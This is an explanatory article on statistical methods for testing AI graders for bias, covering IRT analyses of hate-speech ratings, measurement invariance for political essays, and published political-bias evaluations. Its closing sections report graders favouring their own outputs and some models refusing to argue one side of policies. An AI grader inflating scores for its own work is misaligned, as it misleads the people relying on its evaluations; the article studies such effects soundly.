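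The nine graders were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and three Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. For the test of targets, they answered the same ten questions about 5,990 comments, each rated by at least four people, at least 75% of whom had agreed on a single target. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, so the graders' answers determined only the thresholds, severities and target terms.

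A high score here means a hateful comment, so a severe grader is slow to flag comments as hateful. On a smaller set of 70 comments, every model was less severe than the median person, with severity ranging from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability).

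With 14 targets and nine graders, there were 126 target terms, of which 82 were significant. The paper doesn't state the cutoff, but even at the 10% level, chance alone would produce only about 13. The main patterns were:

| Comments aimed at | Compared with each grader's general severity |
|---|---|
| Muslims | All nine graders flagged more readily |
| Jews | Most graders flagged more readily |
| Gay people | Graders generally flagged less readily |
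| Black people | The more capable graders generally flagged less readily, and the less capable ones all flagged more readily |

Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms.

These terms are relative to each grader's own severity. If a grader has a severity of −0.5 and a term of +0.2 for comments aimed at gay people, its severity for those comments is −0.3. It still flags them more readily than a person with a severity of zero would, even though the term alone suggests leniency.

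The tests of individual terms probably overstate their significance. Their degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ratings behind each test, go up to 7,959. That exceeds the number of comments, so the tests must have treated the ten answers about each comment as separate evidence. But all ten came from one call, and halo makes such answers similar. If the leftover correlation between them were .31, as in Sunkavalli's single-call essay grading, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.31 = 3.8 and the standard errors would nearly double. Some of the 82 terms would then no longer be significant. The overall result would still hold, because the joint test of all the terms gave a statistic of 2,723, and dividing that by 3.8 leaves more than 700, compared with about 135 expected by chance.

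### Whose lean the terms measure

A target term shows that a grader departs from the human raters on comments about that target. Roughly,

measured term = grader's lean − human raters' lean.

The human scale corrects for each person's general readiness to flag comments, but not for a lean toward a particular target. So if people flag comments aimed at Muslims too rarely, a fair grader will seem to flag them too often.

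In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found direct evidence that these human raters reacted differently to different targets. They fitted the model separately to comments aimed at Black people and comments aimed at white people, then compared each rater's severity in the two. For the typical Black rater, the odds of a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the comment was aimed at Black people than when it was aimed at white people, compared with 0.97 times as high for the typical white rater. Liberal raters were also more sensitive to comments aimed at Black people than conservative raters were.

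The human scale therefore depends on who the raters are. The typical lean is 0.35 logits for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. If a panel went from 10% Black and 90% white to half Black and half white, its average lean would rise by about 0.15 logits. An AI grader's measured lean would change by the same amount, even though the grader had not changed.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for these differences because hate speech has no agreed correct rating. They think raters from the majority group should move toward the sensitivity of the group under attack. On that view, some of the AI graders' extra readiness to flag would be an improvement.

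Differences between graders are easier to interpret. All nine are on the same human scale, so subtracting one grader's term from another's removes the human raters' lean. This makes the result for comments aimed at Black people more informative than the result for comments aimed at Muslims. On comments aimed at Black people, the more capable and less capable graders mostly departed from the human raters in opposite directions, which a lean in the human ratings can't explain. On comments aimed at Muslims, all nine departed in the same direction, so the cause could be the graders, the human raters or both.

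The comments themselves are another possible cause. Sachdeva and Boudol did not swap targets within a text, so the comments aimed at Muslims contain different insults and threats from those aimed at gay people. The graders also read some questions more literally than people did. About 88% of both people and graders found one comment about violence against disabled people violent, but 75% of the people and only 11% of the graders called it genocidal. If one target attracts more comments of this kind, graders will seem lenient toward that target even if its identity does not affect their ratings.

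Each grader also rated each comment only once. That matters less, because random variation between runs mostly averages out over hundreds of comments. But judging from the degrees of freedom, the smallest target had only about 53 comments, so repeated runs would be useful for that target.

A better test would use comments that stay equally hateful when the target changes, and have every grader rate each version several times. The model could then give all versions of a comment the same θ, and the target terms would no longer depend on how people had rated comments about each group. People would still have to decide which versions are equivalent.

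### Question order and separate calls

Researchers can use the same model to check whether a grader's severity depends on the prompt. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions for the 70 comments, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, and estimated each grader's severity again. Sachdeva and colleagues used the same method, called separated measurements, to compare targets.

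Most graders flagged less readily when the order was reversed. The change was significant only for the four least capable models: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS, whose odds of moving up to a more hateful answer fell by nearly half.

These shifts are 0.27 and 0.61 logits, as large as many leans that a tester would want to find. The order may not explain all of the change, because the reversed prompt also left out the original's example of dehumanizing language. Asking each question in a separate call changed most graders' severity by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax's went from −0.40 to −1.03.

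If a tester grades left-leaning and right-leaning essays with different question orders, a score shift caused by the order will look like a political lean. A constant shift cancels out when both sides get the same order. The grader could still lean under one order and not the other, so the target terms are worth estimating under both.

### Answer options in the wrong order

The thresholds can reveal a problem with the scale. They should rise from one score to the next, because "strongly agree" should require more than "agree". If they don't, they are disordered, and graders tend to skip the scores in between.

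Suppose a criterion is scored 0, 1 or 2, and a response lies in the middle of the scale. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, the response has a 45% chance of scoring 1. With the thresholds reversed, that chance falls to 23%, and scores of 0 and 2 each have a 38% chance. A 1 is then never the most likely score, whatever the response's quality, so the grader is treating the three-point scale almost as a yes/no question.

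Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the thresholds from the nine graders' answers alone, using the original answer options. The thresholds for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking or defending a group were in order. The questions on insult and status each had one step out of order, and those on dehumanization, violence and genocide had no general order.

Agreement statistics mostly failed to reveal this. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The graders scored 0.758 on violence and 0.723 on dehumanization, both higher than the human raters. Agreement was low only on genocide, at 0.547. These statistics measure whether graders choose the same option, so graders that all jump together from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" still agree perfectly.

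People had trouble with these options too. The human scale merges the original options into two for the genocide question and four others, because this made the scale work better. A tester can likewise merge neighboring scores on a rubric until the thresholds are in order, then estimate the leans. Otherwise, a conversion from logits to points may describe scores that the grader rarely gives.

### Graders that separate quality more sharply

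The Rasch model assumes that every grader and every criterion separates good responses from bad ones equally sharply. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider this assumption unrealistic in many settings and let the sharpness vary with the criterion and the grader.

Breaking the assumption can create a false lean, as scale compression does. Suppose right-leaning essays are 0.6 logits worse than left-leaning ones, and the tester has fixed their quality with good human ratings. A grader with no lean exaggerates all differences in quality by half, so its scores put the two sides 0.9 logits apart. The Rasch model predicts a gap of 0.6 and attributes the other 0.3 to a lean against the right. The false lean would mostly disappear if the two sides were equally good on average.

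Supporters of the Rasch approach know that real data often break its assumptions, but they think the data should fit the model. They treat a poor fit as information about the graders, the criteria or the construct rather than as a reason to use a more flexible model. Their main argument is that measurement should not depend on which responses or criteria the tester uses. If one grader separates essays more sharply than another, it may be stricter on weak essays and more lenient on strong ones, so which grader is stricter depends on the essays.

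The graded response model takes the other approach. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses it to test whether graders react to trivial changes in a prompt. It treats four versions of the grading prompt as test questions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The chance that a response gets a score of at least k is

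P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))),

where θ is the quality of the response as that grader sees it, and b_k is the quality at which the chance of a score of k or higher is 50%. The parameter a is how sharply the prompt version separates good responses from bad ones. Each version has its own a and b_k, but all four share the same θ. The researchers chose this model because a Rasch-type alternative would have given every version the same a.

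The team tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among other things, they measured how much the spread of θ among responses with the same score varied between versions, and counted up to 10% as acceptable. The spread varied by 6% when GPT-4o judged the fluency of summaries and by 60% when the smaller GPT-4o-mini did. No model was acceptable on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally made graders of chatbot conversations less sensitive to the wording.

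This design has two gaps as a test for bias. The model forces the thresholds into order, so it can't reveal disordered ones. It also fits each grader separately and centers its θ values on zero, so the quality estimates for that grader include any lean toward a target. To separate lean from quality, a tester would have to add a term for the target and fix the quality values using information from outside the model.

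A Rasch model can fit well overall and still predict scores badly for particular graders or criteria. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the four-term model separately to 17 AI graders and to eight people who had scored the same 1,600 summaries. In both groups, the standardized errors averaged near 0 with a standard deviation near 1, which indicates good overall fit. But the model's large errors fell on different scores in the two groups. For individual summaries on individual criteria, the correlation between the two groups' typical errors was only 0.15. A lean toward one target is also a local error, so it could easily be present even when the model fits well overall.

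A sensible procedure is to fit the Rasch model first, then a second model that lets each grader have its own sharpness. If a target term shrinks to almost nothing in the second model, the grader was probably exaggerating a real difference in quality. If the term stays about the same, exaggeration is unlikely to explain it.

### What the data must look like

Each grader has to score essays from both sides, and the graders have to score some of the same essays. Otherwise the model can't separate a grader's lean from the grader's severity or from differences between the essays. If grader A scores only left-leaning essays and averages 6.5, while grader B scores only right-leaning ones and averages 6.0, the gap could come from any of the three.

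Kennedy and colleagues couldn't ask every person to rate 50,000 comments, so they gave each person 26. Six came from a reference set that many others also rated, and four people rated each comment outside that set. This overlap connected all the raters in a single network. AI graders are cheap enough that every grader can usually score every response, but finding a lean they all share still requires an outside anchor.

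Kimi K2.5 declined to rate 104 of the 5,990 comments, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 44. These missing ratings are a small share of the total, but they could matter if most of them concerned one of the smaller targets, so testers should count refusals by target.

About 10 responses per target seem enough for an 80% chance of detecting a lean of 0.3 logits, given ten criteria, the thresholds from the first example and responses of known, middling quality. But this estimate assumes that the ten marks on each response are independent. Graders also like or dislike particular responses for reasons unrelated to the target, and this affects all ten marks together. If these reactions have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, detecting the same lean takes just over 30 responses per target, and if it is 1 logit, nearly 100. Mignemi and colleagues include a term for such reactions in their model, because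 without it the standard errors will be too small.

Mignemi and colleagues advise against using a small panel of human raters to draw conclusions about raters in general, and recommend estimating each rater separately. The case is stronger for the nine AI graders, which were not drawn at random and may share training data or a base model. The finding about comments aimed at Muslims therefore applies only to these nine graders with this prompt, and any other grader needs its own test.

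## Testing whether a multi-criterion rubric measures the same thing for both sides

A DIF analysis checks a rubric one criterion at a time, while a factor model covers all the criteria together and can also show whether they are related in the same way on both sides. For example, a grader might treat "uses evidence" as a large part of quality in left-leaning essays but hardly consider it in right-leaning ones. The overall scores would then measure different things, even if the two averages were equal.

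### The factor model and its four levels

For each criterion, the model assumes

score = intercept + loading × quality + error.

Quality is a factor, which means that we can't observe it directly and we use the model to infer it from how scores on the criteria rise and fall together. If we measure quality in standard deviations from the average left-leaning essay, a criterion's intercept is that essay's expected score, and its loading is how many points the expected score rises when quality rises by one standard deviation. Suppose "uses evidence" has an intercept of 6.0, a loading of 1.6 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. An average essay then scores about 6.0, and an essay one standard deviation better scores about 7.6.

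Full measurement invariance concerns the entire distribution of scores, which is hard to test. Researchers instead test a series of narrower conditions, each stricter than the last (Sočan, 2026, *Beyond Scalar Invariance*).

Configural invariance means that the same criteria belong to the same factors on both sides. It fails if scores on all five criteria rise and fall together in left-leaning essays, but in right-leaning essays "clear position" and "organization" move together, separately from the other three. The grader would then be judging presentation separately from substance only in right-leaning essays, and a single quality score would not describe both sides.

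Metric invariance also requires equal loadings on both sides. If "uses evidence" has a loading of 1.6 for left-leaning essays and 0.3 for right-leaning ones, the evidence score rises sharply with quality among left-leaning essays but barely rises among right-leaning ones. This is the factor-model equivalent of non-uniform DIF.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. It fails if right-leaning essays score 0.4 points lower on the evidence criterion than left-leaning essays of the same quality, a pattern called uniform DIF.

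Strict invariance also requires equal error variances for both sides. Suppose the errors on "uses evidence" have a standard deviation of 1.2 points for left-leaning essays and 2.4 for right-leaning ones, and the pass mark is 7. An essay that deserves 6.4 has a 31% chance of passing if it leans left and 40% if it leans right. For an essay that deserves 7.6, the chances are 69% and 60%. The grader therefore favors weak right-leaning essays and penalizes good right-leaning essays, even though its average scores are fair.

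Most researchers consider scalar invariance enough for comparing group averages, but Sočan shows that it isn't enough for comparing individuals. Two essays from different sides with the same total have the same expected quality only if the sides also have equal average quality and equally reliable totals. This is the same problem as error in the matching score. In a rubric with five criteria like the one above, the total has a reliability of about 0.90, so if the sides' average quality differs by half a standard deviation, essays with equal totals still differ in expected quality by about 0.05 standard deviations.

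### The testing sequence

The tester first fits the configural model, with separate loadings and intercepts for each side. The second model constrains the loadings to be equal across sides, the third also constrains the intercepts, and the fourth also constrains the error variances. If the fit gets much worse at some step, that level of invariance fails.

A chi-square test can compare the models, but in large samples it rejects the stricter model over trivial differences, so researchers also use fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than one in which the criteria are unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is 0 for a perfect fit and rises with the misfit per degree of freedom. Researchers usually accept a step if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

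These limits come from computer simulations in *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007). Researchers have applied them mainly to questionnaires that people fill in, and even there they are not settled. Meade, Johnson and Braddy found in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (2008) that a limit of 0.002 for CFI worked well in their simulations.

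Perazzo, Granville‐Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, apply the sequence of tests to real data. Their questionnaire has seven questions about whether a five-year-old's teeth interfere with things like eating, sleeping and smiling. When they forced the loadings to be equal for 768 Brazilian and 296 British schoolchildren, CFI fell by only 0.004 but RMSEA rose by 0.018, so the step passed the CFI rule and failed the RMSEA rule. The misfit came from the only question about how the teeth look. When they let that question differ between the two groups, the other steps passed. A comparison of Brazilian schoolchildren with 193 Brazilian dental patients passed for loadings but failed at the scalar step, where CFI fell by 0.013 and RMSEA rose by 0.047.

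### Why the limits are rough guides for graders

The same lean can pass or fail depending on how strongly the criteria correlate. For example, a grader might score 300 essays per side on five criteria like "uses evidence" above, which correlate at .64. If it takes 0.4 points off right-leaning essays on one criterion, forcing the intercepts to be equal lowers CFI by about 0.008, which passes the 0.010 rule but fails the 0.002 rule. RMSEA rises from 0 to about 0.05, which fails, and the chi-square test would detect the lean about 84% of the time.

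If the criteria correlated at only .30, the same lean would lower CFI by about 0.018 and fail every rule. That correlation depends partly on how the tester collects the scores, because scoring all the criteria in one call adds a halo effect that raises it. A limit that suits a survey of forty thousand respondents may not suit a grader that gives most essays a 6 or a 7.

With matched pairs, the tester can calculate a limit on the fall in CFI for the specific grader. The tester swaps the left and right labels in a random half of the pairs, reruns the sequence, and repeats both steps a thousand times. The limit is the fall that only 5% of these runs exceed. It controls only false alarms, so the tester still has to convert any difference into points and compare it with the smallest lean that matters.

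A grader that barely reacts to quality can also pass, because its loadings can be equally low on both sides. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, scored graders separately on invariance and on sensitivity to real changes in what they were supposed to measure. Graders with an invariance of 0.945 had a sensitivity of only 0.319. Testers should therefore report the loadings themselves as well as whether they are equal.

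### One intercept in five

Suppose a rubric has five criteria, each scored from 1 to 10, and the overall score is their average. If the grader marks right-leaning essays 0.4 points too low on "uses evidence", their overall scores will be 0.4/5 = 0.08 points too low.

Suppose the right-leaning essays in a collection are also really worse, by 0.45 points on every criterion:

| Criterion | Left's lead in points | Due to quality | Left over |
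|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Uses evidence | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Reasons clearly | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Answers the strongest objection | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Is well organized | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Overall score | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The developer in the earlier example investigates any gap of 0.5 points or more, so the measured gap of 0.53 triggers an investigation, but the real gap of 0.45 would not. This 0.08-point difference changes the decision only when the left's real lead is between 0.42 and 0.50. If the real lead were 0.20, the measured lead would be 0.28, and neither would trigger an investigation.

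The 0.08-point shift matters more when the rubric or its scores are used differently. If evidence carries half of the rubric's weight, the shift is 0.20 points, the smallest lean that matters in the rent-cap hypothesis. If the developer uses a pass mark near the middle of the scores, a 0.08-point shift lowers the right's pass rate by about 2 percentage points. Anyone who reports results by criterion will publish the full 0.4-point shift.

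### Partial and approximate invariance

Under full scalar invariance, each of the five intercepts must be equal across the two sides, so the whole 0.53-point gap is treated as a difference in quality. Partial invariance lets the intercept that doesn't fit, the one for evidence, differ between sides. With the other four criteria as anchors, the model then gives a quality gap of 0.45 points and a separate gap of 0.40 on evidence. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses this approach for political attitudes, because full scalar invariance is often unrealistic for scales that combine different kinds of questions.

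*Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) uses the common rule that intercepts can be freed as long as at least two per factor stay equal across groups. It had to free one intercept to compare income groups and five to compare countries. Two is a mathematical minimum, and meeting it gives little reassurance. With five criteria, a tester who frees three intercepts is assuming that the remaining two criteria are unbiased, and can't confirm that from the scores.

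The tester usually finds the misfitting intercept by checking which change would most improve the fit, but the result can depend on a chance pattern in one set of essays. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) tested trust questions from 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. Even among the 12 countries that took part in every round, the questions that failed differed substantially between rounds. A freed criterion therefore needs confirmation on new essays, as a DIF flag does.

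Approximate invariance allows small differences on every criterion instead of requiring exact equality on most of them. The best-known method, alignment, starts from the configural model and searches for the largest set of groups with matching values for each loading and intercept. According to Bratt, its inventors first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if up to 20% of these values differ, and later accepted higher percentages. Alignment is most useful for a grader tested on dozens of parties or countries, where exact equality is unrealistic. With two sides and five criteria, it adds little to partial invariance.

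Neither method detects a lean that is equal on all five criteria, which passes as a difference in quality.

### Pairs, impressions and ceilings

The standard two-group model assumes that the left-leaning and right-leaning essays are unrelated. Matched pairs share a topic and often a writer, so their scores are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the model overstates the standard error of the average gap by about 41% and may miss a lean.

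The remedy is the model psychologists use when the same people answer a questionnaire twice. Each pair becomes one row of data with ten scores, five for each version. The model has two correlated quality factors, one per version. It also lets the two versions' errors on the same criterion correlate, because a writer who lacks evidence in one essay will probably lack it in the other. The tester then constrains the loadings and intercepts to be equal across the two versions, in the same sequence as before. If several pairs share a topic, the standard errors must also account for that.

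With well-matched pairs, the tester can also fix the quality gap at zero and let all five intercepts differ. If the gaps in the table had come from such pairs, the grader's lean would account for the whole of each gap, 0.45 points on four criteria and 0.85 on evidence.

Halo is harder to handle because the factor labeled "quality" then partly reflects the grader's general impression of the essay. The criteria fit a single factor very well on both sides, so configural invariance is easier to pass and less informative. Besides using separate calls, a tester who has human ratings on the same five criteria can add a second factor that affects only the grader's scores. This factor captures the part of the grader's impression that people don't share. With the human ratings as a fixed point of comparison, the tester can check whether that part favors one side.

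Scores that bunch at the top can make a fair grader fail the invariance test. Suppose a grader treats both sides alike, but the left-leaning essays are better. On one easy criterion, they would average 9 if scores had no upper limit, and the right-leaning essays would average 8. On a scale that stops at 10, 31% of the left-leaning essays and 16% of the right-leaning ones reach the limit, which reduces a true loading of 1.6 to 1.11 on the left and 1.35 on the right. If scores on the other criteria are far from the limit, the test will wrongly show that this criterion counts for less in left-leaning essays. An ordinal factor model handles this better, provided that each side's scores cover enough of the scale.

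### What researchers have run so far

No published study appears to have run the full sequence on an AI grader with left and right as the groups. Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders comes closest. It tests for severity, halo effects and differential functioning, but it compares collections of essays and does not use a factor model to compare political sides.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* describes another study, which calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items moves together, for each factor of a rubric and compared it across four graders. The paper objects that alpha depends partly on how much the responses differ in quality. In the five-criterion rubric, alpha is 0.90. If the right-leaning essays varied half as much in quality, their alpha would be 0.69, even with the same grader. Comparisons between sides should therefore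 use loadings in points, not alphas or correlations.

### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Many popular scales fail these tests, and researchers who compare countries disagree about whether they need the tests at all. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Invariance?*, argued that the failures are mostly harmless. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that this argument rests on several mistakes. The dispute has five main parts, and which side is right for AI graders depends on the part.

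Methodologists usually take non-invariance as a sign that people in different countries understand the questions differently. Welzel and colleagues show that it can also arise from arithmetic alone, when averages differ and the scale has limits. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), their later reply to critics, they call it an artifact of such scales. Meuleman and colleagues answer that factor models for ordered categories exist for this situation. The example with the loadings of 1.11 and 1.35 shows that Welzel and colleagues are right about the mechanism for graders. But a tester can choose essays of middling quality, which a survey researcher can't do with countries, so the problem is a reason to design the test better rather than skip it.

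They also disagree about how a scale's items relate to what it measures. A factor model is reflective, which means it assumes that an underlying quality causes the scores, so the scores should correlate. Welzel and colleagues think their values index is formative, which means that its parts make up the construct and don't have to correlate. Bratt's example is alcohol consumption, where the total is meaningful even if people who drink beer don't drink wine. Meuleman and colleagues reply that the critics give too little theoretical support for treating values as formative. *Advancing Comparative Research* recommends using theory to decide whether a scale is reflective or formative before fitting a model.

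Many grading rubrics are formative. A medical checklist that gives 5 points for recommending an ambulance and 3 for asking about allergies doesn't require the two to be correlated, so the factor sequence is the wrong test for it. Biased scoring of a criterion still distorts the total, just as a survey that undercounts wine understates how much wine drinkers drink, whether or not wine and beer consumption are correlated. Testers of a formative rubric should check each criterion against matched pairs or human ratings.

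The critics' third argument, that errors cancel out in group averages, fails for graders because only random errors cancel. A lean is by definition a systematic error, and Bratt warns that averaging amplifies systematic errors. Bratt's data do offer the argument some support. Across 39 countries and 546,954 respondents, simple averages of the trust questions correlated at .98 or higher with scores that corrected for non-invariance, although the averages understated the uncertainty.

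Welzel and colleagues prefer to judge a scale by whether it predicts what theory says it should. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, another reply to Welzel, adds that a scale can show all the expected relationships and still be biased. Trusting a grader because its scores correlate with human scores has the same problem, since the scores can correlate even if the grader favors one side. Welzel and colleagues are right to look for evidence outside the rubric, but that evidence has to show how the two sides' scores compare when quality is equal.

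The psychometricians Robitzsch and Lüdtke make the most far-reaching criticism. Bratt quotes them as saying that these tests can't replace "the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". They argue that a comparison can be meaningful even if items work differently in different groups, because the difference may be part of the construct. Freeing an item removes it from the comparison, and choosing which items to free requires assumptions that the data can't test. *To Check or Not to Check?* argues that invariance isn't sufficient either, because the tests don't detect an influence that affects all items equally.

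Most of this carries over. As with DIF, an extra gap like the 0.40 points in the table may be deserved. If it is, a tester who frees that intercept would hide a real weakness. The sequence can therefore help find criteria to investigate, but it can't certify a grader as fair.

The conclusion that unequal treatment can be acceptable does not carry over to AI graders. *The mismeasure of culture*, which is on the critics' side, traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness when schools and employers select individuals, and considers it out of place in comparisons of whole societies. An AI grader is doing selection when it passes or fails single responses, or chooses which of two answers a model should learn from. Even by the critics' account, then, it matters that responses of equal quality get equal scores.

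## How published political evaluations have checked their graders

Most published evaluations of political bias are not about graders. Researchers ask a language model to write about politics and use a grader to judge how fairly it did so. Any lean in the grader then becomes part of the result:

observed asymmetry = asymmetry of the tested model + asymmetry of the grader.

Suppose a grader reads 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer to a request from the left and one to a request from the right, and decides which side got more help. It picks the left in 200 pairs, the right in 50 and neither in the rest, so the observed asymmetry is 15 percentage points toward the left. This asymmetry could come from the model that wrote the answers, the grader or both. Grading more pairs would measure the combined effect more precisely but wouldn't separate the two sources.

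The tester can separate the two terms by giving the same grader control responses, here 200 pairs of answers that people from both sides have rated as equally good. The first term is zero for these pairs, so any asymmetry comes from the grader. If the grader picks the left in 24 pairs and the right in 8, its asymmetry is 8 points, which leaves 7 for the tested model. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for that 7 runs from about 1 to 13, so 200 control pairs are barely enough to show that the model leans at all. The subtraction also assumes that the grader has the same asymmetry on the control pairs as on the model's answers.

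### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) evaluated six models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposing sides and ask for writing ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses to each pair for even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals.

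Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) reused the procedure in *Clash of Languages* and printed their version of the grading prompt. The grader sees both conversations at once and decides whether the model was more willing to help with request A, was more willing to help with request B, or responded to both in the same way. If the requests are for arguments, the grader should also consider each text's evidence and persuasiveness, so a pair of complete essays can still fail if one is much weaker.

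Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the method is now more useful than the scores. The scores mattered to the companies at the time. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, an executive order from President Trump required companies doing business with the government to supply chatbots free of political bias, and defined bias partly by the government's own position on contested issues.

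An even-handedness score doesn't show which side a model favored. Llama 4's 66% could mean that it favored the left in a third of the pairs, or each side in a sixth. Amayuelas and colleagues report separately how often a model favored each side. Two of the models they tested, Solar Pro 3 and Command A, had similar scores of 79.5% and 78.0%. But Solar Pro 3 gave more help to supporters of a policy in 16.9% of pairs and to opponents in 3.7%, while the figures for Command A were 21.6% and 0.4%.

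A grader that slightly overrates the persuasiveness of left-leaning essays will mark some fair pairs as uneven. It will also give its best scores for even-handedness to a model that writes slightly better essays for the right, because the two biases cancel out.

### What a second grader can show

Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade some of the same responses. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94% of pairs, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92%. In a similar comparison, human graders agreed on only 85%. Anthropic also correlated the scores that the graders gave the tested models:

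| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on which model was the grader. That is a reasonable reading, but it answers a narrower question than whether the grader is fair. If two graders score the same responses, the tested model's asymmetry is in both results, and subtracting one from the other leaves

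difference = asymmetry of grader 1 − asymmetry of grader 2.

Close agreement therefore shows that the two graders have similar leans, but both leans may be large. Two graders that each lean left by 8 points will both give a score of 15 to a model whose true asymmetry is 7. Their scores can also correlate perfectly across models. Shared leans are plausible because different developers train their models on much of the same text.

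Much of the percentage agreement could also arise by chance. If two graders each call 90% of pairs even-handed, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 92% agreement is only a little over halfway from chance to perfect. The correlations are based on only six models, so a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval from about 0.16 to 0.98. Llama 4 is far below the other five models and strongly affects the correlation.

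The lower agreement between people also doesn't show that they are worse graders. People with different politics find different arguments persuasive, and grades from a panel that includes both sides would show this. Grades from several models with similar training would agree more often but show less of this difference.

Disagreement is more informative, because it means that at least one grader is wrong or that the rubric allows two readings. In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic describes regrading a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5. Claude's and GPT-5's even-handedness scores differed most for Llama 4, so the researchers read its responses. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had clearly better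 arguments and evidence. Claude gave both kinds of pair a failing grade.

Part of the gap may be technical. Anthropic uses the probabilities Claude assigns to the possible grades, but GPT-5 provides only its written answer, so Anthropic could not match the two graders' thresholds exactly.

Amayuelas and colleagues found almost the same disagreement with newer models. They had three graders judge 2,419 pairs of texts for and against policies on topics such as immigration and healthcare. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed. In 258 pairs, Gemini found that the supporters had received more help and GPT-5.4 mini found no difference. The team read 12 of these pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some, the model being tested had listed the opponents' arguments and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4 mini had counted any substantial text as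 help.

Both disputes can affect a measurement of direction, even though they look like differences in severity. If a model gives evasive answers mostly to one side, a grader that accepts them will miss that asymmetry.

The three graders agreed that the imbalance was largest on gender, immigration and climate change, and that it favored supporters of the policies. In the final results, with Gemini as the grader, supporters came out ahead 11.5 times as often as opponents. This pattern could also arise if the graders shared a political lean, or if they tended to favor the first conversation, because the printed prompt always puts the supporters' request first. A constant tendency to favor the first conversation would not explain why the imbalance is concentrated on three topics, but the tester should still run each pair in both orders. The best support for the imbalance is a count of refusals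 that did not rely on the graders. The researchers searched the texts for refusals, checked each candidate by hand, and found 2.86 times as many refusals to argue against a policy as to argue for it. Most of those came from only three of the 11 models.

### When a company's model grades itself

Anthropic's evaluation used a Claude model to grade Claude models, so self-preference could have biased the results. Chae and colleagues found that graders raise their scores for work that carries their own name, and graders may also recognize their own style without a name. However, GPT-5, a competitor's model, mostly agreed with Claude's grades, and its largest disagreement was over Meta's model. Claude also ranked two competitors' models above both Claude models. These results make strong self-preference unlikely, but they are weak evidence about whether Claude and GPT-5 share a political lean.

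Changing the grader would not address a second objection, which is that Anthropic trains Claude toward its own idea of even-handedness and then measures every model against that idea. Claude may therefore score well partly because it was trained for what the test measures. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of political bias could give quite different results.

Amayuelas and colleagues measured self-preference directly, since all three of their graders had also written some of the texts. They compared each grader's even-handedness rate for its own texts with the average rate from the other two graders:

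| Grader | Own rate minus the others' average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.45 points | −1.4 to 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.23 points | −2.0 to +2.7 |
| Command A | +12.9 points | +9.9 to +16.4 |

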